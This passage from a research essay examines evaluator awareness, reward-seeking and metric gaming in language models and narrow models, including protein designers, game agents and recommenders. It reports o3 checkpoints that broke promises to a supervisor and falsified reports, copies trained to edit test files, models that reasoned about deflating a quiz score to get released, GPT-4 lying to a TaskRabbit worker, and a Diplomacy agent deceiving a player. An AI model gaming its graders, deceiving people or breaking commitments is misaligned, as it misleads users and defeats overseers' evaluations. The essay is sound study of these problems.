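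Later alignment training had mixed effects. On a programming task that was impossible to complete, metagaming barely fell, from 62.1% to 58.3%. On a task that tempted the model to falsify records, it fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and the model also falsified records less. On a quiz where a high score would stop the model's release, it rose from 23.5% to 54.5%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not tell whether the model had stopped thinking about oversight in the falsification task or had only stopped writing about it. Their counts measure a disposition to think about evaluators only as far as the model puts those thoughts into words.

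### Do models act on what they know?

A model could know a lot about tests and still behave the same way in them. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues finding that reasoning models' remarks about being in a test had little effect on their behaviour. When Nayan and colleagues told 35 models that a grader would assess their response, the average rate of compliance with harmful requests fell modestly, from 18.0% to 13.2%. But telling the models that the situation was real lowered it slightly more, to 12.2%, so they may just have taken the request more seriously in both cases.

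Reward-seeking is the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. When a grader rewards exactly what users want, a reward-seeking model and a helpful one behave identically. To tell them apart, researchers need a case where what the grader rewards differs from what the user wants.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and Apollo Research got round this problem by changing what a model believes. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and research papers, describing a grader that rewards one style of programming and users who prefer the opposite style. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped, then gave both copies the same tasks. If both copies follow the preference that their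 documents gave the grader, the model is reward-seeking.

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be simpler, but a capable model might disbelieve it or recognise a test, and some did when the team tried it. When documents described only one party's preference, models tended to infer that everyone else shared it, so a model that switched styles might have been trying to help the user. Giving the user the opposite preference removes that explanation. The documents also never showed an AI acting on the grader's wishes, so the model had no example to copy.

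Let R(G, U′) be the rate at which a model uses a style when the grader wants it and users don't, and R(G′, U) the rate when users want it and the grader doesn't. The plain measure is the gap between the two rates. For comparisons between tasks, Højmark and colleagues used log-odds instead:

gap = ln[R(G, U′) / (1 − R(G, U′))] − ln[R(G′, U) / (1 − R(G′, U))]

This keeps a gap from looking small just because a model nearly always, or hardly ever, uses the style anyway.

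To check the method, the team trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please graders, users or OpenAI's leadership. The measurements identified the right party in most comparisons, but the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. Højmark and colleagues attributed this to weak training, which is plausible since the original model already favoured graders. Even so, the result makes a single reading less trustworthy than a change between two versions of a model that have read the same documents.

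### What the o3 checkpoints did

The team applied the method to four checkpoints from o3's capability training, the same phase that Schoen and Nitishinskaya had examined. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover three programming styles and every pairing of grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European Union law, which served as a control. On average across 14 sets of programming tasks, the grader's influence on the models grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, whichever party the team paired it with. The relative influence of the other three changed little.

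Programming style is harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment with honesty. In one version of the documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other version swapped these preferences. The researchers then gave the model a programming task that it could complete only with a certain file-editing tool, and the model had to promise a supervisor not to use that tool.

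The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. The early checkpoint did so 40% and 24% of the time. The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78, or from about 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds. A second task, which tempted the model to falsify a report, showed a similar pattern.

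The late checkpoint had broken its promise about as often before it read any of the documents, so these figures do not mean that the documents taught it to lie. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behaviour. In one response it recalled that the leadership treated broken commitments as a failure, reasoned that the task's grader would probably only run the unit tests, and then made the promise and broke it.

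Training a model to cheat has a similar effect. Redwood Research had trained a copy of gpt-oss-120b on programming tasks, rewarding it for passing the tests by any means, and it had learned to edit the test files. Gaming a training reward in this way is usually called reward hacking. Højmark and colleagues gave this copy and the original the same documents about programming style. On short Python tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preferred way of building lists was 33 percentage points in the original and 86 in the cheating copy. In Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model that had picked up cheating less readily, the shift was 2 points in the original and 15 in the cheating copy. None of the documents mentioned editing test files, so the copies had learned something more general than how to edit them.

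The experiment measured disposition, since the researchers supplied the knowledge through the documents and chose tasks that gave the model an opportunity. It is the best evidence so far that such a disposition can grow during ordinary capability training, but it comes from one training run, mostly short programming tasks, and checkpoints without safety training. Fine-tuning on the documents may also have changed the models in ways the team did not check. Newer models show at least some related signs. Højmark and colleagues cite a May 2026 Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's activations found traces of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

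There could be no such experiment on AlphaFold 2, which has no beliefs about a grader to change.

### Reading about reward hacking

Højmark and colleagues' documents described what a grader rewards. An earlier paper, Hu, Wright and colleagues' *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), used documents describing how an AI behaves. The Anthropic team generated one collection about a fictional world in which Claude, the company's model, often games its reward, and another about a world in which it never does. The documents discussed reward hacking but contained no examples of it. After training models further on one collection or the other, the team gave them tasks in which reward hacking was possible, such as reviewing a phone from its specifications while "creating a positive impression".

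The largest model initially gamed 4.7% of these tasks. The share rose to 9.1% after it read that Claude games its reward, and fell to 3.5% when it instead read that Claude does not. A smaller model, Haiku, started at 4.1% and changed to 7.2% and 2.9% respectively. Results for two other models in the series were less consistent, and one of them did not game more after reading that Claude does.

Realistic further training removed the most serious effects, such as rewriting the function that tests the model's code. The model had tried this very rarely even before, in 0.09% of cases compared with 0.02% for a model that had read neither collection. Milder effects sometimes survived in weaker form. In another trial, Hu and colleagues trained models to be helpful until the models showed almost no reward-seeking, then put them in an environment that encouraged reward hacking. All of them learned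 to reward hack, but those that had earlier read about Claude gaming its reward reasoned about reward much more often.

This experiment also measured disposition, and it is the clearest case of text alone changing it. The models had ample opportunity to cheat, since they saw the flawed grading code and read that nobody would oversee their private notes. However, they were trained on an unnaturally large amount of text about this one subject, between 92 and 150 million tokens (word fragments). A web-scale training set also contains plenty of discussion of AI systems that cheat, but as a small share of the whole. A model trained only on protein structures sees no such discussion.

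### Does training on one task erase the knowledge?

In the Olmo and o3 examples, further training refined or added to the model's knowledge of tests. But those models were being trained as general assistants. A developer might hope that long training only on proteins or circuit layouts would remove that knowledge.

Forgetting can't happen when the weights are frozen, as in RumiFold-Struct, but it can when developers retrain all the weights, as Liu and colleagues did for Calpha. Recent work gives some idea of how forgetting proceeds.

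Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained a small model on English and French and then fine-tuned it on English alone. The model stopped writing French well before 100 updates, but its internal representation of French stayed largely intact until about update 100 and then began to decay. The model recovered French immediately if the researchers reintroduced it before the decay began, but relearned it much less easily afterwards.

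They studied the same effect more closely in an artificial language, where they knew every rule of the grammar and could leave half the rules out of the fine-tuning data. The model soon stopped using the missing rules in its own sentences. But it could still use them to interpret a text for orders of magnitude more updates. The two kinds of forgetting also depend differently on the learning rate η, which sets the size of each update:

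- time until the behaviour stops ∝ 1/η
- time until the knowledge decays ∝ 1/η²

With a learning rate ten times smaller, the behaviour takes ten times as long to disappear and the knowledge a hundred times as long. This is because the fine-tuning data pushes consistently against the unwanted behaviour but not against the underlying knowledge, which decays only because random variation between batches of data makes the weights drift.

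So fine-tuning on one task can erase unrelated knowledge if it goes on for long enough, and developers can speed this up with weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks weights towards zero. This would be a haphazard way to make a model ignorant of its evaluators, because it could just as easily damage the general skills for which the developer chose a foundation model. The developer would also need a way to tell when the knowledge of evaluators had gone, and the model's answers are not reliable evidence of that.

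A fine-tuned model can fail to recall facts that are still in its weights. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, a small language model, on facts about invented people. Its recall of older facts collapsed and then partly recovered, although the training data never repeated any of them. When the new facts were about real products and their makers, recall of the old facts did not recover by itself. The researchers could restore recall of most of them by calculating how fine-tuning had changed each weight matrix and subtracting the largest component of that change. One shared shift in the model's internal state had been hiding these facts.

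Deliberate removal is often shallow too. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports on versions of a Llama model from which developers had tried to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security. After a modest amount of retraining on the subject, the models treated with two of the removal methods recovered 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy. The retraining data need not contain the removed material. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes earlier work in which small amounts of harmless, loosely related text were enough to restore the knowledge.

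The speed of relearning can be misleading, though. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), a secret that researchers had edited out of a small test model returned within one to three training steps. But the retraining data contained the secret itself, and the unedited model needed two steps to reach the same confidence, so the step count is weak evidence of how much the edit had removed. The paper's better evidence is that a probe could still read the secret's trace perfectly in the edited model.

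These experiments measured knowledge of languages, facts and hazardous subjects. None measured what a model knows about its evaluators after long training on a single technical task. That knowledge might last longer than an isolated fact, because the model learned it from a great many documents about exams, reviews, benchmarks and human taste. If the task uses language, training will also keep much of that knowledge in use. Developers are most likely to erase it if they retrain the whole model for a long time on data with no language in it, but doing so also removes much of the reason for starting from a chatbot.

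### Narrow lessons with broad effects

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also change how a model uses the general knowledge it keeps. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on code with security holes and found that the models then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), it occurs across model families, sizes and fine-tuning methods, including methods that adjust very few weights.

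*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned on the same insecure code but presented it as material for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared. The code was nearly identical in both cases, but the apparent intention behind it differed. The model was responding to what the examples implied about whoever wrote them, which it could do only because it already knew a good deal about people.

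The persona paper also traces the effect to a small set of directions in the model's activations that exist before fine-tuning and correspond to a type of character. When the researchers blocked these directions during fine-tuning, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. When they added the directions to a model without the bad fine-tuning, up to 45.4% of its answers became misaligned. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found further evidence that the original model matters. They could use its activations on a set of test questions before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answers to those questions would be afterwards.

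*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* still calls the cause an open question, and notes that measured rates change substantially when a different judge scores the same answers. Some scoring methods also misclassify a general loss of ability as misalignment.

These experiments measured the models' disposition, but not specifically towards evaluators. They are relevant because a developer who fine-tunes a foundation model on one task can't assume that the effects will stay within that task. In a case that does involve evaluators, the cheating copy of gpt-oss-120b learned to edit test files and became more responsive to a grader's taste in programming style. This can happen without emergent misalignment, however. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found no sign of a hostile character in the o3 checkpoints, even as the models reasoned more about graders.

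### Opportunity

Researchers have studied opportunity least, usually because they build it into the task. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, some o3 checkpoints looked for it themselves, searching for the grader or reading its code in up to a third of their responses. They could do this only because they were working on a computer with files to search.

The quiz in which a high score would block the model's release comes closer to testing the effect of circumstances. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also ran a version in which a low score would block release. During capability training, the model's mentions of evaluation increased significantly in the original version but not in the second. The model had the same knowledge of tests and the same ability to answer badly in both, but answering badly would help it get released only in the original. How often a model shows a disposition therefore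 depends on the situation, and a low rate in one setting is weak evidence of a low rate in another.

For an AI service, opportunity is the easiest of the three to control. Whatever knowledge of tests RumiFold-Struct retains, an amino-acid sequence doesn't reveal who is asking or why, and a set of coordinates leaves little room for flattery. A programming assistant built on the same model might have access to its own tests, their authors' comments and the tools to change both. Its developer can hide the test files, but the assistant needs the rest of the code to do its job, and that code will often show what the tests are likely to check.

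## Can a narrow model game its metric without knowing who measures it?

A narrow model can game its metric without knowing anything about its evaluator. During training, the model produces many outputs. Some score well for the wrong reasons, and training makes those outputs more likely. This trial and error requires only a score. A model with foresight can instead work out what its evaluator will accept and produce that, but it needs to know something about the evaluator to do so.

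*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear case of foresight. In a safety test, OpenAI's language model GPT-4 needed a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a visual puzzle websites use to keep out bots. A researcher suggested hiring someone through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, and passed on the messages. When the worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot, the model wrote in its hidden reasoning that it should not reveal that it was one and should make up an excuse. It then claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. The model had not practised on this worker, but it presumably knew from human text which excuses people accept. A network with random weights could have found the same excuse only by sending strings of letters to an enormous number of workers.

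But many exploits are much easier to find than a convincing lie.

### The hand in front of the camera

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects. It started with random movements, and from time to time a person watched two short clips and chose the one that came closer to the goal. The robot learned to hold its hand in front of the object so that it appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators saw the scene from one angle and could not judge depth. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to see.

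The training method comes from Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. It uses two networks. One controls the robot, and the other, the reward predictor, learns from people's choices to estimate how much they would like what the robot is doing. If R₁ and R₂ are the predicted rewards added up over two clips, the predictor gives the chance that a person prefers the first as

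P(first preferred) = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

The controller trains to raise the predicted reward, people compare some of the new clips, and the predictor learns from their answers.

The controller received only observations of its simulated world and a numerical reward for each action, so it had no information that a person was watching through a camera. Christiano and colleagues also made every episode the same length, because in the standard versions of their robot tasks an episode ends when the robot falls over, which reveals something about the goal.

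The reward predictor, by contrast, was a small model of how people judge clips, and in the grasping task it had evidently learned their mistake about depth as well. The controller could therefore exploit a human weakness that it had no way of representing. A model that knows nothing about people can still exploit their errors if its reward contains them.

### The boat that never finished

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that played CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, and was judged by the game's own scoring program rather than a person. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course but does not directly reward progress towards the finish. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it circled there to hit them repeatedly. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20% more on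 average than human players.

The agent could learn only one thing about the scoring program, which was what actions had earned points. More knowledge of people might have helped, since an agent that knows nothing about them has no way of learning that they care about the finish line. OpenAI suggested showing the agent how humans play, because nearly all of them try to finish the race, or training it on many similar games so that it could infer what a race is for.

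A later experiment complicates this suggestion. Dharna and colleagues describe an OpenAI agent for the building game Minecraft that first learned to imitate a large collection of human gameplay videos, then was trained with reinforcement learning to obtain particular items. By selecting a recipe and closing the inventory at the right moment, the agent could make an item appear without crafting it. The item was useless, but the reward program counted it. A version that had learned only from the first few minutes of human games did not do this. Its developers thought it had a stronger habit of crafting basic tools properly, because players nearly always do so early in the game. If they are right, good examples of the task itself gave more protection than broad exposure to human play.

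### The proteins that AlphaFold 2 liked

AlphaFold 2 can also be the evaluator. *Hallucinating symmetric protein assemblies* (Wicky, Milles and colleagues, 2022) used it to design new proteins whose copies would join into symmetrical rings. The search began with a random amino acid sequence and changed it step by step, favouring changes that improved a score combining AlphaFold 2's confidence in its predicted structure with a measure of symmetry. After a few hundred steps, it typically reached a design that AlphaFold 2 rated highly.

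Wicky and colleagues tried to produce 150 of these designs in bacteria, and almost none gave a useful amount of soluble protein. The few that dissolved slightly failed further tests of their shape and of how many copies had joined together. The search procedure had no neural network of its own, so it had no way to model AlphaFold 2. It kept changing the sequence until the score was high.

The problem lay in the sequences rather than the shapes. When another protein model, ProteinMPNN, generated new sequences for the same shapes, 71 of 96 designs produced plenty of soluble protein, and the median yield rose from 9 to 247 milligrams per litre. Wicky and colleagues gave one reason: they now used AlphaFold 2 to check a few dozen sequences per shape, whereas the original search ran it hundreds of times. Fewer checks made them much less likely to select a sequence that AlphaFold 2 wrongly rated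 highly.

Redesign does not always work. In *Designing novel solenoid proteins with in silico evolution*, Pretorius, Nikov and colleagues (2025) ran a similar search for solenoids, proteins that coil like a spring, and redesigned the results with ProteinMPNN before laboratory testing. Five of the six designs built from helices succeeded, but all 12 built from flat strands failed, although AlphaFold 2 had predicted their structures with high confidence. Some searches for strand-based designs had reached the required score in only five generations. All the strand-based designs coiled to the right, whereas natural ones coil both ways.

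An error in AlphaFold 2 may explain part of this. *AlphaFold 2, but not AlphaFold 3, predicts confident but unrealistic β-solenoid structures* reports that AlphaFold 2 makes this kind of error on perfectly repeating sequences. But proteins made mostly of strands are also hard to design, so the failures are weaker evidence of metric gaming than Wicky and colleagues' 150 designs. Pretorius and colleagues later got two strand-based designs to behave as expected by adding caps to their ends.

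A second evaluator can catch some of these exploits. RoseTTAFold, another structure predictor, was not confident about most of Wicky and colleagues' original sequences. *Design of linear and cyclic peptide binders from protein sequence information* uses a similar check, on the reasoning that two separately trained predictors are unlikely to agree on the same wrong answer. The predictors may share weaknesses, though, so laboratory testing remains the better check. In *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) altered up to 40% of the residues in a protein, sometimes choosing changes that should destabilise it, and AlphaFold 3 still predicted the same structure.

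### How much searching an exploit takes

Whether trial and error finds an exploit depends on how rare the exploit is and how many outputs training tries. If each output has a probability p of triggering the exploit, and the trials are independent, the chance of finding it at least once in n trials is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a model with no information about its evaluator triggers the exploit in one output in a million, while a model with that information triggers it in one in a hundred.

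| Trials | Exploit rate of one in a million | Exploit rate of one in a hundred |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 1% | almost 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | almost 100% |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% | almost 100% |

Over 10,000 trials, a model that doesn't know about its evaluator would be very unlikely to game its metric, while one that does would be almost certain to. Over ten million trials, both would be almost certain to. The two rates behind this comparison are invented, and none of the cases above measured how much knowing about an evaluator raises the real rate.

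The formula also assumes that each trial starts afresh, which makes blind search look weaker than it often is. Suppose an exploit needs six steps, and a random change has a one-in-ten chance of getting each step right. The chance of getting all six at once is one in a million. But if every correct step raises the score and training keeps that step, each one takes ten tries on average, and the whole exploit takes about 60. The boat agent could improve this way because even one extra target earned points.

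A circuit experiment by Bird and Layzell, which Dharna and colleagues also describe, shows that partial credit can lead a search to a high score without the intended behavior. An evolutionary search configured a physical circuit that was supposed to generate a steady signal at 25,000 cycles per second. The score rewarded any output, even noise, to give the search somewhere to start. The search produced a circuit that scored almost perfectly but generated no such signal. The circuit was a radio receiver that amplified waves from nearby computers, which the researchers had not considered when they designed the score. Those waves happened to stay steady for the two milliseconds of the test.

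Developers can also undercount the trials if they count only human judgements. To teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a person made about 900 choices between clips in less than an hour. In that time, a reward predictor trained on those choices scored about 70 hours of the robot's simulated experience. When human judgements train a predictor, the model can search blindly against it for as long as the developer's computers run, even though a few hundred judgements may be too few for blind search to exploit directly.

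### From a lucky find to a habit

One successful exploit changes little unless training makes it more common. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when this happens if the program that checks answers accepts every correct one and some wrong ones. Training rewards all accepted answers equally, so it raises the share of answers that are accepted, regardless of how many of them are correct.

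Let q be the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Let v_w, v_c and v_r be the directions in which the model's weights would move to make wrong but accepted answers, correct answers and rejected answers more likely. Moya and colleagues proved that, in an idealised version of training with small, noiseless steps, q grows whenever

(v_w − v_c)·(v_c − v_r) + q‖v_w − v_c‖² > 0

The first term is positive if learning to prefer correct answers to rejected ones also pushes the model towards the exploit, and negative if it pushes the model away. The second term is never negative, and it grows with q if the directions are held fixed. An exploit that is already common therefore tends to become more common, unless learning the real task pushes the model away from it strongly enough.

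This result does not depend on the model knowing anything about the program that checks it. Moya and colleagues saw the effect in a language model and in contextual bandits, very simple learners that choose one action in each situation. They also proved that a developer cannot tell from the training record which accepted answers are wrong, because the record would be the same if all of them were correct. To identify them, the developer needs outside information, such as Wicky and colleagues' laboratory tests.

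### Knowledge that widens the search

Knowledge unrelated to the evaluator can still make an exploit easier to find. Dharna and colleagues give an example from NetHack, a 1987 computer game set in a dungeon. Klissarov and colleagues wanted an agent to reach a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down. They rewarded the agent as it explored, using a language model to judge what counted as progress in the game.

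The agent succeeded 40% of the time, which was unprecedented, but it usually stayed on the first level. It killed and ate a yellow mould there, which made it hallucinate. During a hallucination, monsters keep changing appearance, and eventually one next to the agent looked like the Oracle. The program that checked the task counted this as success.

Earlier algorithms had never found the trick. Klissarov and colleagues suspected, but did not test directly, that rewards based on a language model had led the agent to explore more of the game, including its rarer mechanics. If they are right, general knowledge of NetHack helped expose a flaw in a checking program, and the language model did not need any information about that program. Removing only the facts about evaluators from a foundation model would not remove this kind of help.

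Dharna and colleagues conclude that foundation models can "supercharge" familiar kinds of metric gaming. Their 26 anecdotes support the claim that this can happen, but they were picked for being surprising, so they cannot show whether foundation models game their metrics more often than narrow models do.

### The four forms of Goodhart's law

According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people use it as a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens. A model's ignorance of who measures it directly prevents only part of one of them.

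Regressional Goodhart comes from ordinary error in the measure. If a score equals true quality plus random error, choosing the highest score also selects for errors that raise the score. When quality and error both follow bell curves with an average of zero and the same spread, a design that scores 4 has a true quality of 2 on average. Higher-scoring designs are still better on average, but by less than the difference in their scores. The error can do more damage if extreme errors are common. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) proves that when the error has a power-law tail that is heavier than the tail of quality, the very highest scores can go with lower quality. A model that doesn't know who measures it is still subject to this effect, because the error is in the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this form of Goodhart's law unavoidable for any inexact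 measure.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when a search pushes the score into a range where its usual link with quality no longer holds. Christiano and colleagues saw something like this in the table-tennis game Pong when they trained the reward predictor only on comparisons from the beginning of training. A program that knew the true rewards made the comparisons in place of human judges. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and kept up the same volley indefinitely. A model's ignorance of who measures it doesn't prevent this either, but collecting new comparisons as training continues helps, as does stopping the search before the scores become extreme.

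In causal Goodhart, a change to the output raises the score without the effect that normally links such changes to quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of longer answers, which may tend to be better because they contain more information. A reward model that has learned this pattern will favour length, and training against it will produce long answers that are no better. The model being trained doesn't need to know why length raises the score. Its ignorance protects against gaming only if the route to a higher score is too obscure to find by chance.

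Adversarial Goodhart involves an agent whose goals differ from those of whoever set the measure. In one version, the agent acts on its knowledge of how the other party will use the measure, so by definition an agent without that knowledge can't do it. In another version, the agent has an incentive to raise the measure and finds a way that its designer overlooked. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the cobra effect, after a story that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them. The boat agent did much the same as the breeders without understanding anything, so ignorance can slow such an agent down but can't stop it.

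In the earlier essay *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Garrabrant recommends keeping the measure secret only against the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, and doubts that secrecy would work against a superintelligent adversary. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* set this form aside because its models were too weak to manipulate their reward deliberately. The o3 checkpoints that reasoned about their graders suggest that developers of general models can no longer assume theirs are too weak to do this.

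### What task data can teach about people

A narrow model starts out ignorant of its evaluators but may not stay that way, because its own task data can describe them. The plainest case is a system that recommends videos and learns from clicks. Such a system can start from random weights and never see a word of text. In a simple design, each user has a list of numbers u, each video has a list v, and the model predicts the chance of a click as

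P(click) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u·v))

Training adjusts the lists until the predictions match the record of who clicked on what. The numbers start out random and come to encode taste, so users with similar lists click on similar things, and videos with similar lists attract the same people. If the model also receives the time of day and each user's recent history, it can learn what people click on late at night or after an upsetting video, and so become a model of human behavior without any general pretraining.

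A video recommender's users are also its evaluators, since each click is a score. Its task is to predict what they will click, so a developer cannot withhold information about the evaluators and still have the model work. If misleading titles attract clicks that users regret, the model will promote those videos even though the developer wants users to be satisfied, and it needs no concept of "misleading" to do so. It also has many chances to learn exploits. If it makes ten million recommendations a day, an exploit that occurs once in a million recommendations will turn up about ten times a day.

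The developer could still withhold a second evaluation from the model, such as a monthly survey that asks users whether they were glad they watched. The survey is a more independent check as long as the answers stay out of training. If the developer trains on them too, the model will learn what people say in surveys.

A model can also learn about people from records of games. Diplodocus, an agent that Meta trained partly on human play, plays a version of the board game Diplomacy in which players may not talk. Dharna and colleagues quote an expert, Markus Zijlstra, whose territory it invaded early in one game. Diplodocus then repeatedly supported Zijlstra's units when doing so had no tactical use. Experienced players read such moves as an offer of alliance. Zijlstra began to cooperate and left an opening, and Diplodocus launched a crippling attack, having deceived him through its moves alone.

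An agent may be able to learn what people prefer without records of their choices if there are people around it. *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences* (2020) found that reinforcement learning agents picked up the preferences of humans in their environment, and that researchers could extract this information to predict preferences from less data. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest in *Thoughts on Human Models* that an AI trained in a world generated by a program is much less likely to model people than one trained on human text and video. But even in a purely artificial setting, a model can learn to tell apart the agents it interacts with. In a robotics experiment that Dharna and colleagues describe, one network set challenges for two others and earned reward when the first did better than the second. It began to push the second robot harder, apparently because it could tell the two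 apart by how they moved, though the researchers never established exactly how it did so.

### Proteins and weather

Protein sequences and weather records reveal little about people. They do carry traces of human choices, such as which proteins biologists thought worth studying and where meteorologists put their instruments. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low in winds stronger than their design allows. A forecasting model trained on those readings could learn to reproduce the error and would score better as a result, but it would learn nothing from this about what a person finds convincing. Christiano's worry that small clues about people add up therefore applies much less to such data than to clicks.

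A weather model can still game its metric. Suppose a storm of strength 1 will hit one of two towns, with equal probability, and the developer scores forecasts by their squared error summed over both towns. A forecast that picks one town has an error of 0 if it is right and 2 if it is wrong, or 1 on average. A forecast of half a storm in each town always has an error of 0.5, so training will favour it even though that weather will not occur. Hiding information about meteorologists from the model would not help, but the developer could use a better score, such as one that rewards the model for giving each outcome its correct probability.

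### Where ignorance makes a difference

A narrow model's lack of information about its evaluator is useful only if the evaluator can be fooled. People, programs with gaps in their checks, and learned predictors such as AlphaFold 2 can all be fooled.

The exploit must also be hard to find by chance within the trials available. Many simulated games don't meet this condition. Dharna and colleagues describe agents for the strategy game StarCraft II that learned to leave the area where they controlled their units. The game's built-in AI then took over and won the battles for them. An agent could easily find this simple manoeuvre by chance, without information about who wrote the program.

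Visual review of chip layouts by engineers is a more promising case. Suppose engineers look at 200 layouts from a model, and they approve a bad layout only if it has an unusual combination of features that looks reassuring. If one layout in a million has this combination, the chance that at least one of the 200 has it is 0.02%. If the model has learned enough about engineers to raise the rate to one in a hundred, the chance is 87%.

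That advantage depends on how the developer uses the reviews. If the 200 verdicts train a reward predictor that shares the engineers' blind spot, and the model then tries ten million layouts against it, the model will almost certainly find even a one-in-a-million exploit. If the predictor gives partial credit for each reassuring feature, the model will need far fewer trials to find it. To keep the advantage, the developer would have to score layouts during training only by physical measures, such as wire length and heat, and have the engineers review them only at the end.

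## How much performance is lost without general pretraining?

The performance a developer loses by training from scratch depends mainly on the amount of task data. With a few hundred examples, a pretrained model usually performs clearly better. With hundreds of millions, the advantage can vanish, as it did when Google DeepMind compared two geometry models that differed in little except their pretraining. Much of the benefit of pretraining comes from data close to the task, and in some fields that data includes no human text.

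### Why breadth can help with a narrow skill

Michaud and colleagues built a task in which training on a narrow skill alone was a very poor way to learn it. The task used parity, which is 1 if a group of bits contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. Each input had four switches and 64 bits, and each switch was assigned its own four of those bits. With one switch on, the correct answer was the parity of that switch's four bits, and with all four on, it was the parity of all 16 assigned bits. The network had to learn from examples which bits belonged to which switch.

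In one experiment, 40 networks trained on an equal mix of the four simple tasks and the composite one. Within two billion examples, 27 of them learned the composite task, most in fewer than 200 million. Another 40 networks trained only on the composite task, and none learned it within two billion examples. Only a fifth of the mixed examples were composite, so a typical successful network had seen at most 40 million composite examples, a fiftieth of the number seen by the networks trained on that task alone.

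The composite task is so hard to learn alone because there are nearly 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits from 64, compared with about 635,000 ways to choose four. A network that finds 15 of the right 16 bits still does no better than chance, so training can't build on partial progress. Once the network can compute the four small parities, it only has to combine four values. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the first layer computes the small parities and the next layer combines them. But networks with a single hidden layer also benefited from the mix (19 of 40 succeeded, though much more slowly), so that can't be the whole explanation.

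Michaud and colleagues warn that the puzzle is "fairly contrived", and it is unclear whether real tasks show effects this strong. The result also doesn't show that a narrow skill needs general pretraining, because the extra data that helped came from the same puzzle. A developer who knew the subtasks could include them and still have a narrow model. This is feasible for chess, where a developer can generate endgames and simple tactics, but much harder for contract law, where nobody could list all the simpler skills involved. Web-scale text covers many of those skills without anyone listing them.

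*A Systematic Study of Behavioral Cloning for Scientific Data Annotation* (2026) found a similar all-or-nothing result in more practical work, training models to label scientific data by imitating recorded actions. On an unfamiliar shape-matching task, a model with random starting weights scored 0% after both 1,000 and 5,000 training steps. A model that had first learned several other tasks scored 69.5% and 77.7%, respectively. Since 5,000 steps is a short run, the zero may reflect slow learning more than a limit on what training from scratch can eventually reach.

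Mixing general text with a small specialist dataset also seems to stop a model from memorising that dataset. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), the data company DatologyAI fine-tuned a one-billion-weight model on about 300 million tokens of text from a single subject (chemistry, symbolic music or mathematical proofs). Error on unseen text from that subject began to rise after about five passes through the data. When the music data was instead mixed into general pretraining as 5% of the text, it could repeat more than 33 times, and the resulting model overfitted less during fine-tuning than one seeing the data for the first time.

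This early mixing closed 23% of the gap in chemistry to a model three times larger that was trained on the subject only during fine-tuning. It closed 81% of the gap in music and 133% in proofs, where the smaller model overtook the larger. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) also found a benefit from bringing general text back during fine-tuning, in tests with only four million tokens of task data. Neither paper tested a model trained without any general text, so they explain part of the benefit of broad training but don't measure how much performance is lost without it.

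### A transfer law from 2021

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured the benefit of pretraining in units of task data. They fine-tuned models on Python code after pretraining on ordinary text, and trained others of the same size on Python from scratch. They then asked how much more Python the second kind of model would need to do equally well. In the range where task data was scarce, the answer followed a simple formula:

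D_T = k · D_F^α · N^β

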